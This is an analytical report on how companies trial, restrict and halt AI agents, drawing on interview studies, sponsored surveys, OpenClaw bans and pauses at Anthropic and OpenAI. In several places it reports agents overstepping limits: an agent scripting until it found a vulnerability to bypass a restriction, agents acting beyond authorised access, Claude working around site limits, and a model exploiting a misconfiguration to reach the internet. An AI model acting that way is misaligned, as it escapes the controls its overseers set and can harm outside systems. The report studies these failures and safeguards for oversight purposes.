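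Pan and colleagues asked developers to rank five categories of challenge. Technical performance came first for 38%, compliance and user trust for 17%, and transparency and governance for 3%. Judging by these figures, safety concerns seem to have little influence on what companies do with agents.

Only 29 people with deployed systems answered, so the percentages represent eleven, five and one of them. If technical performance and compliance were equally common answers, chance would still produce a split at least as uneven as eleven to five about a fifth of the time. The low figure for governance is harder to explain by chance.

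The categories also don't separate safety from other concerns. Defence against attacks falls under "system integration and validation", along with testing and connecting to old software, so neither the 17% nor the 3% measures concern about security. Reliability falls under the technical performance category. If the retailer's agent refunds the wrong customer, its developers would call that a reliability problem, but it is also an unintended action that costs the shop £40.

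A ranking like this measures the difficulties that remain after a team has designed its agent. If the retailer never lets its agent edit customer records, its developers won't have to deal with bad edits and will worry about the accuracy of refunds instead. The interviews support this explanation, since teams told Pan and colleagues that design choices such as read-only access implicitly gave them security. In at least five of the cases, existing security and compliance requirements had limited what the agent could do or where the company could deploy it.

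However, narrowing the task doesn't solve every security problem. In the survey, 69% of deployed systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data, which even a read-only agent can leak. One healthcare team relied on contracts that forbid the model provider from training on patients' records. Such contracts are sensible, but they wouldn't prevent the agent from showing a record to the wrong person.

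For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents, most of them at large technology companies, between February and May 2026. Participants said that teams sometimes avoided safeguards that might reduce performance, even when they recognised the danger. "For efficiency, we run with our eyes closed," one said. Another described a production agent that ran into a restriction on broadcasting messages and spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability that let it bypass the restriction.

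Security probably ranks low for both reasons. Read-only access plausibly deals with most of the danger from an agent that writes bug reports, but design is less likely to have done so for an agent that handles confidential records or can change live systems. If narrow tasks explain the ranking, security should become a bigger concern as companies widen their agents' access, but none of these studies tracked the same teams long enough to find out.

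### Experiments that don't reach production

In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) studied the gap between what companies try and what they use in production. They interviewed 16 people at 12 companies about AI in software development and classified each company by its most advanced use in production. The categories included assistants, which help with jobs such as writing or explaining code; task agents, which take over a bounded job, such as reviewing a code change; and multi-agent workflows, in which a person directs several agents that divide the work.

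| Most advanced use in production | Companies | Companies with more advanced experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants | 7 | 2 |
| Task agents | 4 | 2 |
| Multi-agent workflow | 1 | 0 |

The clearest example of the gap is a company that works under safety regulations. It built an experimental group of agents to assess the risks of malfunctions. The agents break a malfunction into scenarios, judge how severe each one is and produce a table of safety requirements. A person evaluates only the final result, because the company doesn't want human opinions to bias the earlier steps.

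Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues trace the gap to two causes, and this company had both. One is a lack of information. To judge the severity of a lift door opening between floors, for example, the agents would need the design, the control software, the regulations and the safety requirements, which different departments keep in different places. The company's ordinary search system could answer direct questions from well-organised documents but failed on questions that spanned several kinds of source. A system that also stored the links between sources did better, but staff had to define in advance what it should cover for each context, and a version running in the cloud could read only documents stored there.

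The other cause is that the company has no scalable way to verify the output. Software can check that every row of the table has a severity rating, but it can't determine whether "moderate" is the right rating for the lift door. Safety rules also require the company to document the limits of a tool's behaviour, which it couldn't do for agents that may answer the same question differently each time. A qualified person can check the table, but the work grows with the amount of output. All four companies with task agents required human verification, and one safety-regulated company required two people for each code review.

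These causes make each other worse. A reviewer who doesn't know about a backup brake can't judge the lift door correctly either. Giving the agents every document still wouldn't prove that they had used the documents properly.

Confidentiality rules can also make an agent's answers worse. Companies that can't send data outside their premises often have to use smaller local models, which participants found less capable, and may have to withhold some documents from the agent. A developer surveyed about this might well report a performance problem rather than a security one, which is another reason to be careful with the 38% and 17% in Pan and colleagues' ranking.

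Another company, which uses its own programming languages and hardware, has found a use for agents under the same constraints. Its code-review agents are in regular use and reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours. Compilers and tests can check at least part of what such agents produce. The company hasn't extended its agents to the whole development process.

Difficulty in checking the work didn't stop these companies from experimenting, but it did keep some experiments out of production. This evidence comes from only four companies, and the other eight may have had experiments that the participants didn't know about. Four of the large companies each had a single participant.

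### Stronger models and newer interviews

Pan and colleagues' results are already dated, because the teams they interviewed used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 came later. By early 2026, its estimate for the best models had reached about 15 hours, as Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) note in *The Enterprise AI Playbook*. A ten-step limit that suited a model in mid-2025 may now prevent an agent from doing much of what it can.

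Lyu and colleagues' participants found that rules and fallbacks they had written for weaker models held back stronger ones, and one participant called them "shackles". Fixed workflows and step limits partly make up for a model's weaknesses, so companies will probably loosen them as models improve. Companies have less reason to give up read-only access, because it limits the damage from a mistake or an attack however capable the model is. Of the 80 builders Lyu and colleagues surveyed, 81% rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the model's instructions, for example through narrow access and human authorisation.

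Better models haven't solved the verification problem either. Eighteen of the 20 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed lacked a trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good. One had run the same agent twice with the same model and settings and got different scores, which makes it hard to tell whether a change has improved the agent. A model provider can also change an agent's behavior by updating the model, even if the team has changed nothing. One team that Pan and colleagues studied kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break its agent's workflow.

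Interviews from June to August 2026 suggest that people still prefer similar limits. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that in a follow-up survey, 98% of respondents were more willing to approve an agent's request if it was for read-only access, and 82% if the agent was working in an isolated environment. About 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, which is hard to reconcile with the 69% of Pan and colleagues' systems that retrieve such data. The two surveys asked different people, and individual users may refuse access that their employers grant. Respondents may also not act as they say they would when an agent asks for permission, and a third admitted that they had become less careful over time.

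The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 12 of whom worked at the same technology company, gave agents relatively small tasks. This made the work easier to review afterwards and meant they didn't have to watch it in progress.

### The companies that are missing

Interviews with companies that run agents can't show how many other companies gave up on agents or never started using them. Pan and colleagues' interview guide included a question about abandoned prototypes, but all 20 of their case studies were systems with real users.

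Pereira and colleagues deliberately chose successful AI deployments. Between August 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed people about 51 deployments that were in regular use and delivering measurable value. Only ten involved agents that completed tasks without human intervention. These agents handled large volumes of repetitive work with clear measures of success, and people could recover from the agents' errors.

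One of the ten buys stock for a supermarket chain with about two dozen stores. Waste reportedly fell by 40% and empty shelves by 80%. Pereira and colleagues write that the agent makes purchasing decisions autonomously, but the project lead they quote describes it as "telling them what to buy". The chain may therefore have kept a person in the process.

Across all 51 deployments, the median productivity gain was 71% where people reviewed only exceptions or a small sample, compared with 30% where they approved every output. Pereira and colleagues point out that companies tend to require approval for regulated or high-stakes work and to use lighter review where mistakes are recoverable, so dropping approval would not necessarily raise a company's gains to the higher level.

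They also report that security never killed a project in the 12 cases with complete data, but they studied only successful projects, so they couldn't have found one that it had killed. Their questions about earlier attempts are a little more informative. In 61% of cases, an earlier AI project at the company had failed, and participants mostly blamed broken processes and a lack of business leadership, not security. But these companies all tried again and succeeded, so the sample still excludes any company whose security team had permanently banned agents.

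A large American bank wanted an AI assistant in its mobile app, but its security policy forbade software outside its own network, and the models it wanted ran in the cloud. The bank eventually built a system that replaces names, account numbers and amounts with fake values before a customer's request leaves the network, then restores the real ones when the answer returns. An executive said that such projects take several years to set up. A researcher who visited partway through would have concluded that the policy had blocked the assistant, when it had only delayed it. The bank can reuse the system for later projects, including a planned scheduling agent, so the next trial should be quicker.

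Delays like this can also lead employees to try AI tools without their employer's knowledge. A security review at a semiconductor manufacturer found employees using about 1,500 AI tools, and doctors at some hospitals started using AI transcription without waiting for approval. Most of these tools probably weren't agents, but the same could happen with agents that anyone can install.

Managers may not know how their staff use agents, and staff may not know the company's rules. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes interviews at one software company between July and September 2026. Of 65 employees, 59 either didn't know of any AI policy or were unclear about its details. A form asked ten employees whether AI carried out actions by itself. One said it did so unsupervised, three said it needed approval, two said no and four weren't sure. The sample is small, and one member of staff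 conducted all the interviews. But a researcher who interviewed only the head of engineering at a company like this could easily record limits that most of the staff don't know well.

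## Surveys on mishaps, controls and stalled pilots

Surveys can reach companies that gave up on AI agents or never started using them, unlike interviews with companies that run agents, but few surveys do. The US Census Bureau samples nearly every kind of employer but asks almost nothing about agents. Most surveys about agents cover only companies that already use them or are considering it.

### What the Census Bureau found

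The Bureau regularly asks a sample of about 1.2 million US businesses how they are doing. Between November 2025 and February 2026 it added detailed questions about AI, and about 117,000 businesses responded (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). About 18% used AI in a business function, and about 22% expected to within six months. Large firms use AI more, so the 18% rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Most users (57%) had AI in three or fewer functions, and sales and marketing was the most common.

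Only about 10% of the businesses the Bureau contacted responded. With 117,000 responses, random error is tiny, but a large sample wouldn't correct the bias if firms interested in AI were more likely to respond.

The U.S. Census Bureau has no figure for agents. Its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) mentions "virtual agents" only as an example of AI, and a simple chatbot would probably count as one. An earlier version included a question about particular AI applications and technologies, but the Bureau replaced it, according to its *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025). Since agents are a kind of AI, 18% is a rough upper limit on the share of firms that had formally adopted them that winter. The limit is rough because employees sometimes use AI tools that their firm hasn't adopted.

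The Bureau also asked firms with no plans to use AI for their reasons. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* and its accompanying article report that about 63% of these firms in North Carolina said AI didn't apply to their business, about 22% said they didn't know enough about it, about 22% had concerns about privacy or security, and about 7% cited cost. Since 56.4% of the state's businesses had no plans to use AI, about one in eight of all businesses in the state had no plans and cited privacy or security. The state's adoption rates closely match the national ones, so the reasons may be similar elsewhere.

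However, firms could choose several reasons, so security may not have been the deciding one. The answers also concern AI in general rather than agents specifically. A retailer that uses AI for marketing but abandoned a refund agent over security, for example, would not be asked the question. The Bureau didn't ask about agents' access, approvals, logs, mishaps or abandoned trials.

*AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the UK's technology department (DSIT), describes a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses that included questions about agents. The survey ran from February to May 2025, and its results were weighted by business size and sector. About 16% of businesses used AI, and 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. Businesses were more likely to face significant barriers in implementing agentic AI (32%) than any other type of AI, compared with 18% for text generation and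 other language tools. Most businesses said their concerns about trust hadn't prevented or delayed their use of AI. The survey is old enough that the 1% is probably far too low now.

### How many companies report mishaps

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an analyst firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents. All the respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents.

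TechInformed reports that at 65% of these organisations, an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. This includes 29% that reported a measurable impact and 36% that reported only a near miss. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) presents these two figures as shares of the 65%, but they add up to 65%, so they must be shares of the whole sample. That means about 59 organisations reported a measurable impact, rather than about 38.

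EMA didn't break the impacts down by type or severity. A leaked customer database and a brief outage could both count.

The 65% figure is also a poor guide to how often any one agent misbehaves. SecureWorld reports that more than 43% of the organisations ran between six and 20 agents, and nearly 40% ran more than 20. If each agent independently had a 5% chance of acting out of scope in a given period, a company with 20 agents would have a 64% chance of at least one such action.

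Companies can report only the mishaps they notice, and they probably missed some. Just over a third of respondents knew of no case of an agent acting outside its scope, but 47% of the sample had no automated central list of their agents.

Other surveys used different definitions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) covers permission violations and security incidents. Zorz's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* covers research by Salt Security, another security company.

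| Source | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TechInformed, on EMA | An agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% |
| TechInformed, on EMA | The same, with measurable impact | 29% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Agents exceed their permissions occasionally or sometimes | 53% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Zorz | An AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | About 75% |
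| Radar Digital | Unauthorised operations, known or suspected | 49.8% |

Suppose the refund agent tries to open a supplier's invoice and the system refuses. A manager could report this as a near miss in EMA's survey and a warning sign in the one Zorz describes, yet reasonably say that no security incident had occurred. If the agent instead merges the records of the two J. Patels, it harms a customer, but a manager asked about exceeded permissions might leave this out because the agent had permission to edit both records.

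Small differences in wording matter too. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, only 8% said agents *never* exceed their permissions. EMA's respondents could say they *knew of* no out-of-scope action, and just over a third did. A careful manager who has seen no violations might give EMA's answer but hesitate to say that violations never happen.

These figures strongly suggest that unintended actions are not rare among large companies with many agents, but they can't show even roughly how much a typical mishap costs.

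### Confidence and controls

In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Only 32.7% limited agents to the access their task required. Another 38.1% gave broad standing access that staff reviewed periodically, and 7.9% gave broad access that staff rarely or never reviewed. Nearly 11% gave agents all the permissions of whoever deployed them, and almost 9% had no consistent process.

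At least 61% of the sample was confident without applying least privilege, even if everyone who applied it was confident. Some of them may think that a periodic review removes any excess privileges. While 45.5% of the sample was only "somewhat" confident, 48.5% was "very confident", so at least 16% was very confident without applying least privilege. Randolph Barr, Cequence's head of security, suspects that such confidence comes from having a policy that staff have agreed to follow, not technical limits that enforce it.

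Governance as a whole shows a similar gap. About 92% of EMA's respondents were confident that their governance could keep pace with agents, while only 21% of the 3,235 leaders Deloitte surveyed in 24 countries said they had a mature model for governing agents. For Deloitte, maturity includes clear limits on what agents may decide, real-time monitoring and full audit trails. A company that is still building these may be confident that its governance will keep pace and also say that it isn't mature yet.

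The figures on audit trails also depend on how strict the question was. About 46% of EMA's respondents couldn't easily and completely produce a record of one agent's actions over the past 30 days. In the survey Zorz describes, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. In Salt Security's survey, just 12.5% fully tracked their agents' actions. A retailer that logs every refund an agent issues but not the orders it reads could answer yes to the question about visibility and no to the other three.

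Shared logins are another example. According to a figure cited in Stojan's article, 31% of organisations let agents operate under a person's identity. In EMA's survey, only 3% said that agents shared or inherited credentials, although nearly 11% gave agents the full permissions of whoever deployed them. These answers needn't conflict, because an agent can have its own account and still have all the permissions of the person who deployed it.

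None of the companies had to demonstrate these abilities. A better test would be to give each company the name of a randomly chosen agent and ask for that agent's records by the end of the day.

### Stalled pilots and their denominators

*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that about 30% of agentic AI pilots had been paused indefinitely or discontinued, and that security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of stalls. These two figures can't be multiplied to show that security stopped about 15% of pilots.

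TechInformed explains that EMA asked respondents what had happened to *most* of their pilots that didn't reach production. 19% said most had been paused indefinitely, 12% said most had been formally discontinued or abandoned, and another 12% said most had been restarted from scratch. The first two answers make up the 30%, or 31% in Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, which also calls the figure a share of pilots, though it is a share of respondents.

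Suppose one company runs 20 pilots and pauses the only one that fails, while another runs two and restarts both. Half of the companies would report pausing most of their unsuccessful pilots, but only one of the 22 pilots would be on hold.

The 48.5% seems to have yet another base, because EMA probably put the question to all 202 respondents, including people whose pilots had mostly succeeded. The figure matches 98 of the 202, and the 22.3% who cited gaps in identity and access management matches 45. No whole number of the roughly 62 respondents in the 30% group would give 48.5%.

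These respondents evidently often blame security for stalled pilots, but we can't calculate how many pilots it stopped. Their jobs may also have influenced their answers, since 91% worked in technology functions and a finance director at the same company might have blamed the cost.

Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* argues that companies stay in pilot mode mainly because returns are uncertain and most can't justify production beyond narrow efficiency gains. SecurityBrief UK reports that a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, instead attributes this to difficulties with governance, validation and safe scaling. These explanations overlap. If a retailer has to check every refund to keep its agent safe, the agent may no longer save enough money to be worth deploying, and the company could record the reason as either security or cost.

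Dynatrace also found that about half of agentic AI projects were still at the proof-of-concept or pilot stage. That doesn't mean half had stalled. A company that starts a six-month pilot every three months always has two in progress, even if every pilot succeeds.

Two other EMA results are better evidence of whether safety concerns stop companies from using agents altogether. A security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment at 67.8% of the organisations, but only 2.5% (five organisations) had paused deployment over risk or governance concerns. Security reviews therefore seem to delay particular deployments much more often than they end a company's use of agents. However, EMA combined delays with cancellations, and its sample excluded organisations that had already given up on agents.

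A stopped pilot can also remain dangerous if its credentials still work. Mascellino reports that many abandoned pilots had credentials and production access that nobody had removed.

### Why 98% and 12% can both be right

In a survey for Caylent, which helps businesses use Amazon's cloud, 98% of 200 senior leaders said they would let agents make production changes on their own under specific conditions (Redmond Channel Partner, *Enterprise AI Agents Move Into Production, Putting Guardrails in the Spotlight*). In a study of 500 companies by Infosys and HfS Research, only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data (Business Standard, *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*, 2026).

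The same manager could agree with both. She might let an agent release a tested fix to the shop's website if staff can reverse it, but refuse to let it read every customer's record. The phrase "under specific conditions" also lets respondents assume whatever safeguards they would need, so it is surprising that even 2% said no.

Plumb's (2026) *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* reports a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* covers a second study by the Cloud Security Alliance.

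| What respondents accepted or preferred | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous production changes under specific conditions | 98% | Redmond Channel Partner |
| Some actions that needed human approval a year earlier | 70% | Zorz |
| Certain production changes after automated checks alone, now or within a year | 56% | Plumb |
| Changes to a production environment with nobody checking | About 30% | Zorz |
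| Fully autonomous deployments | 13% | The Paypers |
| Broad access to sensitive data | 12% | Business Standard |
| An agent that closes incidents alone, with human review afterwards | 8.5% | Redmond Channel Partner |

Acceptance falls as the question allows the agent more freedom. Differences in who was surveyed can't explain the whole pattern, because the 98% and the 8.5% come from the same 200 leaders, and the 70% and the 30% also come from a single survey. Part of the gap between 98% and 8.5% arises because the 8.5% chose the option as their favourite, while others might have accepted it without preferring it.

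The 70% would include a retailer that used to approve every refund and now lets the agent issue those under £5, even if staff still approve everything else. It is therefore not the share of companies that generally let agents act without sign-off.

According to The Paypers, 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and require human review for riskier ones, which is much the same division that the approval experiments support. Another 24% keep a person involved in most tasks. However, when an agent exceeds its scope, only 11% block the action automatically. Another 38% require approval from a person, who may give it too readily, and 24% require only a log entry.

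VentureBeat's 56% was down from 75% in a survey a month earlier. Companies may have become more cautious after July, when an OpenAI agent escaped its controlled environment and hacked another AI company. Different companies may also have answered the two surveys, so the fall isn't good evidence of a trend until later surveys confirm it.

### Who answers and who pays

An earlier EMA study found that 2% of organisations with more than 500 employees had no plans for or interest in agents, according to BetaNews' *Rapid adoption of agentic AI runs ahead of security readiness*. But the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that only 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used any AI in their operations in spring 2026. A firm can be interested in agents without using AI, and EMA's firms were larger, but differences in how EMA and the Census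 Bureau find respondents probably also help explain the gap.

Some surveys deliberately exclude companies that don't use agents. AAP reports that an Economist Enterprise study, supported by the cybersecurity company Rubrik, covered 804 business leaders who all already had agents running in their systems.

Wording can change the results of even a careful survey. The Census Bureau used to ask whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% said yes in late 2025, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. In November the bureau began asking about any business function, and the share rose to between 17% and 20% over the following months. Adoption may have grown a little, but most of that jump probably came from the new wording. Results varied even more across 16 surveys from mid-2024, which put work-related AI adoption anywhere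 from about 5% to 40%, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes.

Most of the surveys about agents have a sponsor with something to sell. Cequence sells protection for agents, and so does Zenity, which commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's report on permission violations. The Alliance names Token Security, another security company, as the sponsor of its second study. Rubrik sells a product that undoes agents' mistakes. A finding that most companies have lost control of their agents helps all four sponsors market their products.

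A sponsor can influence a survey without inventing results, through the choice of questions, respondents and headlines. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers. The figure in the title is less alarming than it first seems, because few responsible managers would say that their controls need no improvement, so a high percentage was likely whatever condition the controls were in. EMA's question about how companies give agents access is more useful because it is about what companies do.

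Sponsors also have different interests. Caylent benefits when companies deploy more agents, and it led with the finding that 98% would accept autonomous changes. The same survey found that 54.5% of respondents named security teams as a top blocker, compared with 16% for engineers, and that few wanted agents to close incidents alone. Those results are somewhat more credible because they don't help Caylent's case for autonomy, although they do suit a company that can also sell guardrails. Infosys and Deloitte sell advice and implementation, so they can gain from finding both strong demand and weak preparation.

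Surveys by security companies and by Caylent both show that companies want agents and that security slows them down. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the respondents mostly work at large companies already interested in agents, a shared weakness that having different sponsors doesn't correct.

### Which choices the surveys describe

The Census Bureau's data mostly cover whether a firm uses AI at all, which it decides before considering an agent trial. They suggest that more firms forgo AI because it isn't relevant to them than because of security concerns, but they don't show what happens at firms that do want agents.

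Surveys provide little data on companies that deploy an agent without a trial. In the survey Zorz describes, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. That figure doesn't measure how many skipped a trial, because a company can run a trial and still lack safeguards, or have good safeguards without running one.

Caylent's list of uses that companies were piloting, deploying or evaluating has the best evidence on trials in which the agent can't change anything real. About 48% of companies included agents that propose changes to infrastructure or cloud settings, which resembles shadow mode if people carry out the changes, and 48.5% included agents that deploy code outside the live system. Neither figure shows how many companies chose this kind of trial because live access seemed too dangerous.

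EMA's figures on stalled pilots are the most relevant to trials with live access because many of those pilots had real credentials, but EMA didn't separate them from sandboxed ones. Caylent's 98% is weaker evidence about such trials because it describes what leaders say they would allow, which is easy to promise when the conditions are unspecified.

The surveys provide more evidence about wide deployment, but estimates of how common it is vary. In EMA's sample, 46% were scaling agents across several departments and production workflows. Caylent found 23.5% with agents broadly deployed across engineering and operations, and Infosys and HfS found 16% with agents deployed across the whole enterprise. The numbers fall as the definition gets stricter, so the surveys may be more consistent than they look. Almost 60% of the companies in the Infosys and HfS study used even their most advanced agents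 for simple, rules-based tasks. Infosys and HfS attribute this caution to gaps in governance, data access, accountability and cybersecurity. Deloitte's finding on governance also applies mainly to wide deployment, since a small trial can be safe without a mature company-wide system.

Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio describes another way that a limited trial can turn into wide access. He told Zorz that companies find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt a useful workflow, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". That order reverses the usual advice to start with narrow access and widen it in stages. If he is right, some companies run a trial but skip the hard part, which is deciding what the agent may do, though his employer sells tools for restricting access.

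To find out whether safety concerns prevent trials, researchers would need a random sample of businesses, including those without agents. They could ask each business about the last agent it considered, including what access it planned to give the agent, whether it ran a trial, and why it stopped if it did. The Census Bureau already surveys such a sample and has proposed repeating its AI questions with minor changes. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) describes additions on generative AI, employment and business uncertainty, but none on agents that companies decided not to use.

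## Company decisions to start, restrict or halt trials

Accounts of individual decisions can show what prompted a company to act, what it stopped or allowed, and what had to happen before it went further, while a survey answer can reduce the decision to a single word, such as "security". Few of these detailed accounts are public, and many come from the companies themselves, so they do not reliably show how common each kind of decision is.

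### Bans on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people install on their own computers. It can browse the web, run system commands, edit files and use online services, and it gains new abilities through add-ons called skills. It became popular in early 2026, at first under the names Clawdbot and MoltBot.

Several companies have told staff not to use OpenClaw. Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, three South Korean internet companies, banned it because of security weaknesses, according to *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The entry is an AI-generated summary and does not make clear whose data OpenClaw had exposed. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, which quotes Wired, describes similar orders from Jason Grad, whose technology startup has 20 employees, and from a Meta executive,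 who told his team they could lose their jobs if they disobeyed. *Company-Wide Security Alert* is CloudOne Digital's notice to its own staff.

| Who decided | What the order covered | What that wording left open |
|---|---|---|
| Naver, Kakao and Danggeun | Use of OpenClaw | Unclear |
| Jason Grad, for his startup | Company hardware and accounts linked to work | Personal computers with personal accounts |
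| A Meta executive, for his team | Regular work laptops | Separate machines, and other teams |
| CloudOne Digital | Company devices and every environment the company manages | Personal devices with no connection to company systems |

CloudOne Digital objected that OpenClaw could connect to email, run commands and install extensions, and Grad called it "unvetted and high-risk". Both objected to what the tool could do rather than to damage it had already done at their companies. They had good reason to worry, as Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* lists the problems that emerged within two months, including a critical flaw that let attackers run their own code, more than 800 malicious skills, and tens of thousands of exposed installations that didn't require a login.

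These bans mostly prevented employees from installing OpenClaw on work laptops outside any planned trial. An employee who does this may give the agent access to everything on the laptop, with no spending cap and no log that the company can read. A company can forbid such installations and still test OpenClaw in a sandbox. The Meta executive's order does not rule out such a test, because it covers only regular work laptops. CloudOne Digital's ban is stricter because it covers environments the company manages, which would include a sandbox on its own servers.

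Meta, Naver and Kakao all develop AI themselves, so their restrictions on one product are weak evidence that they feared agents in general.

Grad described the tool as "currently" unvetted, which suggests that he might reconsider once someone has vetted it. But as reported, neither his message nor the other orders included criteria for approving OpenClaw. Adversa AI points out that banning one product doesn't cover the next one with a similar name and similar powers. The kitchenware retailer could avoid both problems with a general rule that no agent may run on a machine that can reach customer records until the IT department has tested the agent in a sandbox and given it its own account.

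### Whether staff obey a ban

Adversa AI is certain that staff will find a way around a ban, but offers no figures. It is a security company that urges firms to test agents in sandboxes and attack their own defences, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Nobody seems to have published a count of employees who used OpenClaw after their employer banned it.

There is some indirect evidence on whether employees would defy a ban. Pereira and colleagues describe a semiconductor manufacturer that found its employees using about 1,500 AI tools, though using a tool without approval is different from defying a ban. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Many people drop inconvenient checks when the product lets them, but they may be far more careful when they could lose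 their jobs.

A company can measure part of a ban's effect itself. Suppose the retailer scans its 400 work laptops and finds OpenClaw on 30 before a ban and on 6 a month later. Installations on work laptops have fallen by 80%, but if 12 of the 24 employees who removed the agent moved it to their own computers and forwarded their work email to it, the number of users has fallen only from 30 to 18. The company would also find those 12 agents harder to monitor or switch off. Offering an approved agent alongside the ban would give staff less reason to move theirs to a personal computer.

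### Two laboratories stop their own work

AI laboratories have also restricted their own use of agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company considers the real-world impact minimal.

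*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. The cut applies to all internal evaluations until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean-language summary of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could still run any evaluation that doesn't need the live web, so it narrowed its agents' access without ending its trials.

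According to the same summary, Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures by specifying which sites the agent should work on, what it could do and where the network boundary was. But people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and on automated checks.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the records of recent evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something forbidden in evaluations that used its own sandbox software. It did find several mistakes in how people had set up sandboxes, and models had made use of them, though without compromising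 any outside system.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. It did so because a research model had exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access.

News reports give a less clear timeline. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, dates the model's internet access to 2 September, possibly an error for 20 September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, reports that the decision to pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that it was reviewing its agents' unexpected behaviour on federal websites. The Associated Press may have dated the pause to its announcement. OpenAI had more than one reason for concern that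 month, and these accounts don't establish how much each contributed to the decision.

At the time, OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI itself judged whether it had met this condition, and outsiders had no way to check. It resumed after eleven days, with a ban on internet access during frontier training, and announced this on 23 October. A day earlier, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. This doesn't prove that OpenAI resumed too early, since such tests are meant to find weaknesses, but it shows that a confident company can still have gaps in its defences.

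Other conditions are easier to check. OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and anyone with access could time it. During the pause, OpenAI also published a paper. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, though OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration for now.

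### How laboratories differ from ordinary firms

Laboratories work with unreleased models and deliberately set some of them dangerous tasks, whereas the retailer uses a released model to issue refunds. A laboratory may also run enough tests to see very rare behaviour. If an agent did something alarming once in 100,000 runs, a laboratory would see about ten cases in a million runs. The retailer, with 600 tickets a day, would wait more than five months on average for its first case.

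Stopping also affects a laboratory and a retailer differently. A laboratory can run many tests on a simulated copy of the web, but a retailer's refund agent can't issue refunds without access to the payment system. The retailer can put its staff back on refunds the same afternoon, though, while a laboratory that stops training may delay its next model. A laboratory can also retrain a model that misbehaves, whereas a company that buys an agent can only change the agent's access, instructions or supplier.

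The laboratories' experience is still relevant to ordinary firms. The cases Anthropic described in October came from work that companies routinely give to agents, such as web searches, form filling and data collection. These cases were much less severe than the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and they resemble the case of the refund agent that looks for a finance password when a payment fails.

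TechTarget notes that several of the summer's incidents at laboratories involved an accidental internet connection or a configuration error. If companies with specialist security teams make these mistakes, a retailer's IT department probably will too. Before the agent starts, the retailer could ask a tester to try to reach the live payment system from inside the sandbox.

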